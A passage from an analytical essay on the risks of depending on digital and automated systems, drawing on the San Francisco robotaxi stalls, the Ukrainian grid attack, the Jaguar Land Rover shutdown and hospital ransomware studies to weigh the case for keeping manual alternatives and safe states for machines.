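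A modest overload is enough to cause long waits. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute, but 25 arrive each minute. The queue then grows by five every minute. After half an hour, 150 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will stand still for more than seven minutes, blocking other traffic. This can lead to more stops and more requests.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day in most areas. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, an average of about two per car. In more than 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, treats each stop as a separate car when it describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes,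 including ordinary congestion.

The cars handled the dark signals correctly most of the time. Waymo counted more than 7,000 that its cars crossed that day, according to a passage quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. But the cars were vulnerable because hundreds of them relied on the same remote staff, while human drivers at dark signals could each decide alone when to go. Stanford CIS also points out that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff might have to move them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

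*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and firefighters had to move a third that was in the way at the substation where the power cut had started. One public transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

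Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher's call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The hotline was supposed to help when a car got stuck, but it became overloaded at the same time as the remote staff and for the same reason.

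SFMTA accepts that it can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, and it had already argued for more disclosure from robotaxi companies before the blackout. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled signals. Both parties have a stake in the explanation. The delayed ambulance is harder to dispute than the overall traffic figures, because the dispatch records give the times of the calls. SFMTA does not say whether the patient was harmed.

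Waymo says it can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), the company also planned an update to make the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively." As with traffic cones, the trade-off is that a car that hesitates less may sometimes go when it should have waited.

Nobody attacked the robotaxis that day, and their models made few known mistakes. But an attacker who could knock out many traffic signals, or overload the remote staff in some other way, could presumably strand a fleet without deceiving any of the cars.

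### The Ukrainian grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They used the distributors' own remote-control software to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. Operators at one company watched the cursor move across a screen and couldn't take back control. The attackers had entered the companies' office networks months earlier through emails with infected attachments, then stolen passwords that let them reach the control systems.

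The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They erased computers, damaged the devices that linked the control rooms to the substations, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage.

Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, although the distributors operated with damaged control systems for months. The distributors passed the test for over-reliance that day because their crews could restore supply without the computers before most customers came to serious harm.

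The crews could do this because the substations still had working manual controls and the staff knew how to use them. A more modern grid might have better protection against intruders but fewer people who have ever operated a substation by hand. It also helped that the outage was fairly small, since crews who can visit dozens of substations in an evening might need days to visit a thousand.

### The halt at Jaguar Land Rover

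A car factory has no manual fallback comparable to closing a circuit breaker by hand. After detecting an intrusion at the end of August 2025, the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its computer systems to contain the damage. Production stopped for about five weeks, began to restart gradually on 8 October, and took several more weeks to return to normal.

The factory machines and the workers were still there, but modern car production depends on software to order thousands of parts, deliver them to the line in the right sequence and track each vehicle. Staff couldn't do this work on paper at anything like normal speed, so the company sent most production workers home.

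The halt also spread to suppliers whose computers were working. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit body that rates the severity of cyber incidents, estimated that the halt affected more than 5,000 organisations and cost the UK economy £1.9 billion. That figure comes from a model rather than audited losses, but it is plausible given that the company normally built about 1,000 cars a day in Britain. The government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion to help protect the supply chain.

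The carmaker's case shows how long a large organisation may need to rebuild its systems after an intrusion, even with plenty of money and outside help. Making cars is not a critical function in the sense used here, because people can wait five weeks for a new car. A five-week outage at a hospital or water company would do far more harm.

### Ransomware in hospitals

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's computers or files until someone pays. Criminals usually get it into hospitals through deceptive emails or known flaws in outdated software. It can stop electronic records, scanners, drug dispensers and patient monitors all at once. During a 2020 attack on Universal Health Services, a large American hospital chain, a clinical worker reported using paper for everything. During a 2022 attack on CommonSpirit Health, emergency nurses in Washington state called 911 for help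 because they had more patients than they could care for.

McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, in *Hacked to Pieces?*, give both examples but note that many attacks cause little or no disruption. To measure the effect on patients, they built a database of ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021. It includes 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals. They linked these attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

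A hospital under attack sends away ambulances and treats a different mix of patients, so simply comparing death rates before and during an attack would be misleading. The researchers therefore focused on patients who were already in hospital on the day the attack was discovered. These patients had arrived before anyone at the hospital knew about the attack, so it couldn't have affected which patients were admitted.

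They compared these patients with others who had left the same hospitals in the previous five weeks. This creates another problem, since patients who are still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home. To correct for it, they made the same comparison at hospitals in the same state but a different local market, which had not been attacked. The estimated effect is

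(D₁ − D₀) at attacked hospitals − (D₁ − D₀) at comparison hospitals

where D₁ is the death rate among patients in hospital on the day of the attack and D₀ is the rate among those who had already left.

The *Supplemental Appendix* to Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay's published study, “Hacked to Pieces?”, puts the gap D₁ − D₀ at about 2.8 percentage points at the comparison hospitals and 4.0 at the attacked ones, before adjusting for patients' age and illness. The difference, about 1.2 points, is the estimated effect of the attack. After adjustment, the estimate is 1.27 points, a 34% increase relative to the average death rate of 3.74%. This is roughly one extra in-hospital death for every 79 Medicare patients already admitted when the attack began.

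The researchers repeated the analysis using hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later as the comparison group, and found an increase of 1.40 points, or 38%. The agreement is reassuring because hospitals that eventually suffer an attack probably resemble one another more than they resemble hospitals that never do.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The 95% confidence interval for the main estimate runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 points. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowers the estimate slightly, to 1.15 points, but widens the interval to just include zero. The earlier version by McGlave and colleagues used a broader set of comparison hospitals and found an increase of 0.77 points, so the estimate depends considerably on which hospitals are used for comparison.

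It is also unclear how many of these patients would otherwise have survived for long. The earlier version found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some patients who died in hospital might therefore have died soon after leaving anyway, or the effect may have been too small to detect with that measure. ThreatDown, a security company with an interest in publicising such deaths, quotes an estimate of 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The estimate gives a sense of scale, but it excludes patients with other insurance.

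In the earlier version, the rise in deaths was larger in the 31 attacks that led to diverted ambulances or delayed care, at 1.3 to 1.9 points. It was larger still for Black patients, at about 2.2 points. McGlave and colleagues connect this to other research in which strain on hospitals harms Black patients more than white patients, but their own data can't identify the reason.

### How neighbours absorb the patients

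Hospitals hit by ransomware treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In the paper's earlier version, ambulance arrivals fell by 26% and revenue from outpatient scans fell by 44%. But the total number of emergency visits in the surrounding area did not change, so nearby hospitals must have taken in nearly all of the missing patients.

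A cyberattack on one hospital can also strain others nearby. During a month-long attack on four hospitals in 2021, two nearby emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases, according to the American Hospital Association (2023). Neprash and colleagues nevertheless found no clear rise in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. Their estimate for hospitals in the same area was 0.13 points, well within the range of chance.

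Neighbouring hospitals could help because their computers were working. Only about 4% of American hospitals suffered a ransomware attack in the six years of the study, and most attacks left nearby hospitals unharmed. If an intruder shut down a supplier that every hospital in a city used, patients would have to travel much further. The study therefore can't be used to predict the effects of such a shared failure, except that they would probably be worse than those of the attacks it covered.

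When an attack disables a hospital's digital systems, ambulances can take new patients to a neighbouring hospital, but patients already in intensive care may be too ill to move. This may be why deaths rose among patients already in the attacked hospitals, even though the area as a whole treated as many emergencies as before.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Cause | Duration | What people did instead | Main harm |
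| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update | Hours to about ten days | Paper records, repairs by hand | Cancelled flights, postponed operations |
| US flight departures, 2026 | Flood of data after work on a router | 4¾ hours | Kept aircraft on the ground, used surviving radio and radar | Thousands of cancelled flights |
| San Francisco robotaxis, 2025 | Power cut and overloaded remote staff | Several hours | Emergency crews and Waymo staff moved cars | Delayed ambulance and fire crews |
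| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Intrusion | Up to about six hours | Closed breakers by hand | 225,000 customers without power |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Intrusion | About five weeks | Almost nothing could replace the systems | About £1.9 billion |
| US hospitals, 2016–2021 | Ransomware | Up to three weeks | Paper records, neighbouring hospitals | More deaths in hospital |

The length of an outage is a poor guide to its harm. Jaguar Land Rover's outage was the longest and cost a great deal of money, but the delay in making cars did not endanger lives, whereas some of the hospital patients were at risk within hours. The halt to US flights affected the whole country but caused no crash, because aircraft on the ground could stay there and those already in the air could still land.

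A good substitute for the failed system shortened an outage or reduced its effects more reliably than a quick technical repair. Ukrainian customers had electricity again long before the distributors had rebuilt their control systems. CrowdStrike corrected its file in 78 minutes, but its customers still spent days recovering. The substitutes worked partly because the failures were limited in area or duration. None of these cases shows what would happen if a large region lost its power, hospital computers and telephone network together for a week.

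Ordinary software faults and conventional intrusions caused most of the large losses, and none came from deceiving an AI model. AI-driven machines played a central part only in the San Francisco case, where the trouble came from a power cut and a shortage of people to answer requests. Interference with satellite navigation has affected far more flights than any of these cases, but it causes a receiver to miscalculate rather than deceiving a trained model.

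This list includes no case of an attacker fooling an AI model, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Until recently, few critical services depended on trained models for moment-to-moment decisions, so attackers had little to gain from fooling one. They also had easier methods, such as stolen passwords and deceptive emails. Attackers would have more reason to try in a city that relies on thousands of robotaxis, or a hospital that moves all its samples by robot, though the easier methods would probably still work there.

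## The argument for reducing dependence, premise by premise

Ukrainian engineers restored power by hand, and American hospitals took in patients from neighbours hit by ransomware. Several writers on security argue that societies should keep such alternatives on purpose and stop some kinds of dependence from growing. Their reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. Nobody can make attacks and faults negligibly rare.
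2. Critical functions would suffer severe harm from them.
3. Failures can strike many systems at once.
4. Alternatives reduce that harm at an acceptable cost.
5. Firms and users will provide too few alternatives unaided.

If all five premises are true, society should limit some of its dependence on digital systems and maintain alternatives. The argument is convincing for a fairly short list of critical functions, but much weaker against automation in general, because machines often do less harm than the people they replace.

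### Where the authors differ

In *A Rubicon*, the security specialist Dan Geer comes closest to defending the whole argument. He starts from the idea that dependence is the source of risk and can be indirect. A shop that never uses satellite navigation still depends on it if its delivery drivers do. He concludes that a free society needs an "accessible, continuously exercised analog option", meaning non-digital methods that people keep using.

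In *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, recommends giving up some of the benefits of digital technology, but only in systems that national security depends on. Its summary, reprinted in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, also advises the government not to regulate systems that aren't critical.

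The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote about accidents, not attacks. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, with tight coupling, where one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. He also warned that safety devices add complexity, so they can cause accidents as well as prevent them.

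In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. But they expect AI to bring broad benefits, and they criticise people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. They therefore share Geer's concern with preparing for failure, but not his wish to hold on to a non-digital world.

### Can defenders make attacks rare?

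The best reason to doubt the first premise is that defenders now have AI too. Kapoor and Narayanan note in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that automated tools have for years found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

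Geer interprets similar evidence less hopefully. In August 2016 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest between fully automatic programs. Geer saw it as a turning point for defence, but noted that any security tool can help an attacker. He assumes that attackers have a permanent structural advantage. He calls this assumption conservative, so it is better understood as a rule for cautious planning than as an established fact.

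The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might temporarily upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended.

Formal verification goes further than searching for flaws. Engineers specify exactly what a program should do, then prove mathematically that it always does so. With AI that can write computer-checked proofs, this should take much less work, and it could eliminate whole classes of programming error.

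However, a proof covers only what somebody thought to specify. Unitree's cloud service gave robots' secret keys to anyone with an account. A proof would have prevented this only if the specification had required the account holder to own the robot. Trained models are harder to specify, because nobody can define a pedestrian exactly in terms of pixels. A satellite receiver with flawless software would still accept a well-made false signal.

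Systems also keep changing. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025), a report from the main US scientific advisory body, finds that digital systems are growing in complexity and scale faster than the capacity to secure them. It adds that improving a system often means repeating the full security evaluation. *Restoring Trust*, a book chapter on protecting industrial equipment, quotes two Idaho National Laboratory specialists who warn that "we cannot certify any system fully secure."

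Better defence can therefore make attacks much rarer without making them negligible. How rare they become matters a great deal, because a backup that is worth its cost against a failure every 20 years may not be worth it against one every 2,000 years.

### How severe the harm would be

Sceptics point out that people have been predicting digital catastrophe for decades. The Cato Institute's *Dealing with Cyberattacks* says that very little of the expected mayhem has happened, and nothing comparable to a war or the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also notes that the sectors most at risk have tightened their security.

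This is a fair objection to the most dramatic forecasts, but the premise doesn't require a catastrophe on that scale. The rise in deaths at hospitals hit by ransomware is already severe harm. The past may also be a poor guide if capable attackers are waiting. *Past Is Prologue* (2025), from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, cites American intelligence officials on a Chinese campaign known as Volt Typhoon. They say it aims to gain access to critical infrastructure in advance, for use in a crisis or conflict.

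If they are right, a quiet decade is weak evidence of what would happen in a war. But access doesn't guarantee that an attack would work or that the damage would last. The attackers who cut power in Ukraine had months to prepare, yet most of their victims had electricity again within six hours.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

Another objection is that human operators also cause harm, often more than the machines that replace them. The best evidence comes from driverless taxis. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Together, the two figures imply about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026.

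The figures cover about 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo also reports 95% (55) fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. It counts every crash its cars were in, whoever was at fault, and compares the total with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Waymo's researchers estimate the crash rate for human drivers from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven. They match these records to the types of vehicle and road and the places where Waymo operates. The data on Waymo's own crashes comes from reports that a federal regulator requires, but the company supplies the mileage figures itself.

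Waymo has an obvious interest in the result. Police records also complicate the comparison, because companies have to report even minor bumps involving driverless cars, while human drivers often don't call the police. A comparison that ignores this difference would make driverless cars look worse than they are.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this by reading descriptions of driverless cars' crashes and judging which ones a reasonable person would have reported. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund. Only 22% of crashes across all the highly automated vehicles they studied clearly or possibly met that standard. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. They hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often.

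TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million driverless miles. The 68% figure doesn't conflict with the 82% figure, because the first is for crashes worth reporting to the police and the second is for crashes with injuries.

The benefit varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). A new city might therefore see a much smaller gain than the average suggests.

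Even so, this is strong evidence that returning these cars to human drivers would lead to more injuries. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because the miles were driven in ordinary service. A single flaw can affect a whole fleet, while human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time. Waymo's recall in June 2026, for example, covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis. If a hostile update caused about one in five of them to injure someone on the same day, that would offset all 841 crashes avoided.

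Nothing like this has happened. If the chance of such a failure were 1% a year, it would cause about eight injury crashes a year on average, far fewer than the hundreds the cars appear to have prevented. The risk of a shared failure therefore justifies having a way to stop the fleet safely and other ways to carry passengers, but not getting rid of the cars. Crash rates leave out other harms, such as the 40-minute delay that a stopped robotaxi caused an ambulance in San Francisco.

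### Failures that strike together

Digital systems create new ways for failures to coincide. Danzig (2015), in *Why Digital Systems Weaken Resilience and 6 Steps to Offset That*, notes that processes that used to be independent now share a point of failure. An attacker can also coordinate failures across these processes, perhaps with no warning.

Spare equipment may not protect against a deliberate attack. Three identical pump controllers protect a water company well against random faults, but an attacker who finds a flaw in one can use it on all three. Geer therefore distinguishes redundancy (more copies of the same thing) from diversity (different mechanisms that don't fail for the same reasons). A hand-operated valve would add more protection against that attacker than a fourth controller.

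Geer goes further and argues that redundancy makes deliberate attacks more dangerous. This is true when breaking into any single copy does harm, as with copies of patients' records. An identical controller that stays switched off until needed probably neither helps against the attack nor adds to the danger.

The main objection to the third premise is that large shared suppliers have better security than small organisations could afford, so sharing reduces the total number of failures. But in the earlier example of ten hospitals, sharing a supplier left many more patients without care.

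Society can use several strong suppliers instead of one strong supplier or ten weak ones. *Into the next generation of digital protection* (2025) reports that telecommunications became far more reliable after several networks replaced a monopoly. Suppose five of the ten hospitals use one strong supplier and five use another, and each supplier fails independently on 0.1% of days. At least some hospitals will lose service on about twice as many days as with a single supplier, but all ten will lose it together on only one day in a million.

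That figure assumes the suppliers are independent, which is hard to check. Geer gives the example of Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that affected the leading chipmakers even though the companies designed their chips separately. Even with two independent suppliers, a failure that closes five hospitals leaves three hospitals' patients without care if the remaining hospitals can take in the patients of only two.

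### What an alternative is worth

An alternative is worth its yearly cost k if

k < p × r × L

where p is the chance of the failure in a given year, L is the loss it would cause, and r is the share of that loss the alternative would prevent. If there is a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss, and the alternative would halve the loss, it is worth up to 0.01 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $50 million a year.

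The term k should include every drawback of keeping the alternative, such as staff time, slower ordinary work and any new weaknesses. Paper records in a hospital, for example, need storage space and training, and people can lose or steal them.

The hardest number to estimate is p. Engineers can estimate how often a pump wears out from records of similar pumps, but an attacker changes methods when old ones stop working. With the other figures unchanged, the limit on spending moves in proportion to p:

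| Yearly chance of failure (p) | Most the alternative is worth per year |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $5 million |
| 1% | $50 million |
| 5% | $250 million |

The test is still useful when p is uncertain, but the most likely value can be misleading. Suppose analysts think there is a 90% chance that p is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The average is 0.59%, so the alternative is worth about $30 million a year, six times what it would be worth if p were 0.1%. A planner who ignored the less likely estimate would spend far too little.

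The loss L is uncertain too. Geer stresses that when a few extreme events cause most of the damage, the average depends almost entirely on those events. Suppose nine in ten failures cost $1 billion each and the rest cost $91 billion each. The average is $10 billion, but a record of ten past failures has about a 35% chance of including no large one. Planners who relied on such a record would put L at $1 billion and conclude that the alternative was worth only $5 million a year.

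Attackers can wait until an attack would do the most damage, for example by targeting a power grid during a heatwave. Attacks are then most likely when L is highest, so multiplying an average p by an average L gives too low an answer. But a good alternative may discourage some attackers, because a victim that can keep working has less reason to pay a ransom.

Some harms, such as deaths, have no market price, but governments often put a monetary value on preventing a death so that they can compare safety measures. If that value is $10 million and the failure would kill 500 people, the deaths add $5 billion to L and raise the limit from $50 million to $75 million a year.

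Other harms, such as a loss of trust in elections, are even harder to price. In such cases, a government can set a minimum that must survive and look for the cheapest way to guarantee it. Danzig takes this approach, proposing that digital weaknesses must never leave the United States unwilling to make, or unable to act on, a decision fundamental to its security.

Geer doubts that calculations of this kind can work, because he thinks society's total dependence is impossible to estimate. He also thinks that keeping human skills "will not be justified by any balance sheet." He is probably right that people tend to underestimate hidden dependence, which is a reason to choose higher values of L. But if we rejected every estimate, the argument would justify unlimited spending on any alternative, and governments would have no way to choose between generators and paper records.

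### Alternatives that decay

The most practical objection to the fourth premise is that people forget how to use alternatives they never need. In November 2002, a Boston hospital lost all its computers and went back to paper for four days. Geer, in *The Future of Security*, says that doctors and laboratory staff over 50 could cope, but most of the others couldn't. The older staff had worked on paper before. This is only one case, and Geer gives no measurements, but it fits the evidence on airline pilots' navigation skills.

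Decay lowers r, the share of the loss that the alternative prevents. If r falls from a half to a tenth, the alternative's value drops from $50 million a year to $10 million, so drills that kept it working properly would be worth up to $40 million a year. An organisation that pays for a backup but not for practice may bear most of the expense and get little of the protection.

An alternative that people use every day doesn't decay in this way. Geer's example is cash, which shops and customers can still use when card systems fail because they handle it all the time. He also points out that society has already paid for its existing non-digital systems, so keeping them costs much less than rebuilding them later. But they still cost money to run, and the cost per user rises as people leave. Countries that went straight to digital systems never had these alternatives, so k may be much higher for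 them.

Switching to manual work also takes away help that people need in an emergency. Danzig acknowledges that digital systems help people see what is happening, coordinate and move supplies where they are needed. A hospital working on paper can keep treating patients, but it may struggle to find out which nearby hospital has a free bed. The best alternative is therefore sometimes a second, simpler digital system. Danzig's suggestions include systems stripped down to do less, which have fewer flaws, as well as human checks and non-digital parts.

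### Why firms and users may buy too little

A firm compares the cost of an alternative with its own losses, not with everyone's. If it bears a share s of the total loss, the alternative makes financial sense for the firm only if

k < s × p × r × L

If s is 20%, a firm would spend up to $10 million a year on an alternative worth $50 million to society. Jaguar Land Rover's shutdown affected more than 5,000 other organisations, many of which had no say in how the carmaker protected its computers.

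People also tend to underinvest in their own protection. Danzig observes that users commonly buy less security than they could because it costs money, slows their work or is inconvenient. Geer adds that as protection improves and failures become less frequent, people assume they are safe and become more dependent, so the next failure does more damage.

Liability and insurance could in principle correct this without further government action. If courts made firms pay for the losses they caused others, s would rise towards 100%. Insurers could then charge lower premiums for firms with working backups, much as they can for buildings with sprinklers.

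Liability works well for moderate losses that strike one firm at a time. But a firm with $1 billion in assets would go bankrupt before it could pay for a $10 billion disaster, which limits how much the threat of liability can influence it. Victims may also struggle to prove which of several suppliers was at fault, as the dispute over the router that stopped US flights suggests.

Shared failures are a problem for insurers too. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will rarely get more than 20. If one flaw affects all the clients at once, the insurer will usually get no claims, but once a century on average it will owe $10 billion. Premiums set to cover the average yearly loss, which is $100 million in both cases, would take a hundred years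 to add up to that much.

Geer raises a different problem. People share risks through insurance partly because none of them knows who will be unlucky. Detailed data on each client's security could show who is most at risk, and safer clients might then refuse to share costs with the others. But insurers could also use the data to reward clients that practise with their backups.

Insurance and liability therefore weaken the fifth premise for ordinary business losses but not for failures that hit many organisations at once. Governments may not do better. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience requires many agencies and organisations to fund and coordinate their work, which the US federal government does badly. Restricting AI companies is politically easier because the executive branch can act alone. Danzig adds that technology may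 change faster than the rules, so he proposes that regulators specify the result and let firms decide how to achieve it.

### Three different conclusions

People often draw one of three conclusions from these premises without distinguishing between the three. The table shows which premises each conclusion relies on. Each conclusion justifies government action only if premise 5 is also true, since otherwise firms and users would protect themselves.

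| Conclusion | Premises | Further claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use less automation | 1, 2 and 3 | The harm avoided is greater than the everyday benefits lost |
| Automate but keep alternatives | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | People will keep the alternatives in working order |
| Delay automation until it is secure | 2 and 3, with premise 1 true now but not for good | Security will improve enough to make up for the benefits lost by waiting |

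Using less automation makes most sense when premise 4 fails because no good alternative is possible. Perrow thought society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power for this reason. But he thought modest improvements were enough for aircraft and chemical plants, so his theory isn't a general case against technology. His verdict on nuclear power also shows how focusing on accidents can mislead. Nuclear plants have killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, whose smoke does harm every day. The crash figures for robotaxis raise the same difficulty for anyone who wants fewer of them.

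Automating while keeping alternatives has the best support, because society keeps the everyday benefits and pays only for the backup. A report from CNAS (2016), which also published Danzig's report, contrasts military systems that are digitally enhanced with those that are digitally dependent. A hospital that can still run its emergency tests by hand is digitally enhanced, because it can work without its computers, though less well. The case for keeping alternatives is weakest where they cost too much or people won't practise using them.

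Delaying automation until it is secure is hard to reconcile with the first premise. Danzig calls digital insecurity "ineradicable" in the abstract of *Inherent Cyber Insecurity and Our National Security*, and if he is right, the delay would never end. If Waymo's comparison is accurate, delay also results in about three extra injury crashes for every million miles driven by people instead of its cars.

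A delay is easier to defend if it has a specific, achievable condition. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. Geer wants developers to make sure, before society comes to depend on an algorithm, that people can find out why it made a decision, because going back afterwards would be costly and perhaps impossible. A hospital could delay its dependence on delivery robots in a similar way. It could use them straight away but keep enough porters until a drill has shown that urgent samples still reach the laboratory without the robots.

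## What resilience requires and which measures work

A hospital that keeps enough porters to carry its urgent samples can lose its delivery robots without endangering patients. The porters limit the harm an attack can do, though they don't make the robots harder to attack. The best evidence for this kind of preparation comes from Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company that kept most of its business running, partly by hand, after ransomware disabled its computers in 2019. Sweden's new system for paying by card without a network has not faced a serious test, and many of the EU's rules on robots don't apply yet.

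### Robustness, redundancy and resilience

A robust system keeps working under attack, and a redundant one has a spare. Resilience is the ability to keep a function above its minimum level during a failure and to restore it quickly. Suppose a hospital uses a robot to deliver samples to its laboratory. Adversarial training makes the robot more robust against printed patches. A second robot adds redundancy, though the same patch would probably stop it too. The delivery service is resilient if urgent samples still reach the laboratory when neither robot can move.

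Feng and colleagues treat recovery separately from robustness because robots often can't undo physical damage. They propose measuring recovery by deliberately causing faults, then recording how often the robot's fallback works and how long it takes.

### Measuring the loss

One way to measure the damage from a failure is the area between normal output and actual output over time:

loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt

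where Q(t) is the output at time t as a percentage of normal. A laboratory that runs at 90% for one day loses 10 percentage-point days. If output drops at once to q% and then recovers in a straight line over T days, the area is a triangle, and the loss is ½ × (100 − q) × T.

The table applies this to the hospital laboratory from the earlier example, which normally runs 1,000 tests a day and needs to run 400 of them for emergencies.

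| Failure | Loss in percentage-point days | Tests not run on time | Time below the 40% minimum | Shortfall in urgent tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls to 20%, recovers over ten days | 400 | 4,000 | 2.5 days | 250 |
| Falls to 60%, recovers over ten days | 200 | 2,000 | None | None |
| Falls to 20%, recovers over two days | 80 | 800 | 12 hours | 50 |

The two-day failure has the smallest total, but it is worse for patients than the fall to 60% because it leaves the laboratory 50 urgent tests short, and doctors can wait only six hours for those results. The fall to 60% delays 2,000 tests, but all of them can wait.

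Choosing measures by total loss can therefore misdirect spending. In the worst of the three failures, cutting the recovery time from ten days to two removes 80% of the loss, while training staff to keep output at 60% removes only half. But only the training keeps the laboratory above its minimum throughout. Without it, the laboratory would have to recover completely in one day to get from 20% back to 40% within six hours.

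### Stops and limits inside the machine

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023) requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. Releasing the stop must not restart the machine. The law treats the stop as a backup to other protection, which must still be in place. This is sensible because a person who needs a second and a half to react and press the button would be too late to stop a robot arm that is half a metre away and approaching at one metre per second.

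Limiting a robot arm's speed makes any stop more effective. Suppose a scanner takes 0.1 seconds to detect a person, and the brakes then slow the arm by 5 metres per second every second. The arm travels about 20 cm before it stops if it was moving at 1 metre per second, but only about 3 cm if it was moving at 0.25 metres per second.

Robots that work beside people also need limits on force. Feng and colleagues cite ISO/TS 15066, an international specification that lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate. The same force does more damage when it is applied over a smaller area. A force of 100 newtons may only bruise when spread over 10 square centimetres of padding, but it will cut when applied through the edge of a knife. A force limit that makes an arm safe with a soft gripper therefore doesn't make it safe with a blade.

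A stop button wired directly to a robot's brakes is safer against an attacker than one in a phone app, because it still works when someone has taken over the robot's main computer.

### Safe states for an arm, a car and a drone

A safe state is the condition a machine is designed to enter when its sensors or controls are no longer reliable. For a robot arm, this usually means stopping, but cutting the power can be dangerous because an arm without brakes sags and a suction gripper drops what it is holding. Under the Machinery Regulation, a failure of the power supply or network must not make a machine drop its load or prevent it from stopping. An arm with good brakes may still stop with someone's hand trapped under it, so people also need a way to push it clear.

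Stopping is much less safe for a car on a motorway. If a car halts in its lane just beyond a bend, a driver travelling at 108 km/h might first see it from 100 metres away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking, that driver would need about 120 metres to stop, and would hit the car at more than 50 km/h. The hard shoulder is a safer place to stop, but slowing gently from the same speed takes about 15 seconds and 225 metres, and the car has to steer and watch for traffic throughout. It can do this after an attack only if it has a second set of sensors and a second computer that the attack hasn't reached.

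A drone in flight can't immediately enter a safe state. If a 2-kilogram drone cuts its motors at a height of 50 metres, it hits the ground with nearly 1,000 joules, compared with 36 joules for the 50-kilogram delivery robot at walking pace. It can hover only until its battery runs out, and to fly home it needs to know its position, which a spoofer may have falsified. Descending at 2 metres per second takes 25 seconds, during which a drone that doesn't know its position could drift 125 metres in a moderate wind. A controlled descent is probably the best choice over fields, but not over a crowd or a motorway.

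The safe state therefore depends on where the machine is, and reaching it may require equipment that has just failed. It also depends on how many machines enter it together. Waiting at a dark traffic light is a sensible precaution for one robotaxi, but hundreds waiting at once can block ambulances, as in San Francisco.

### How Norsk Hydro kept working

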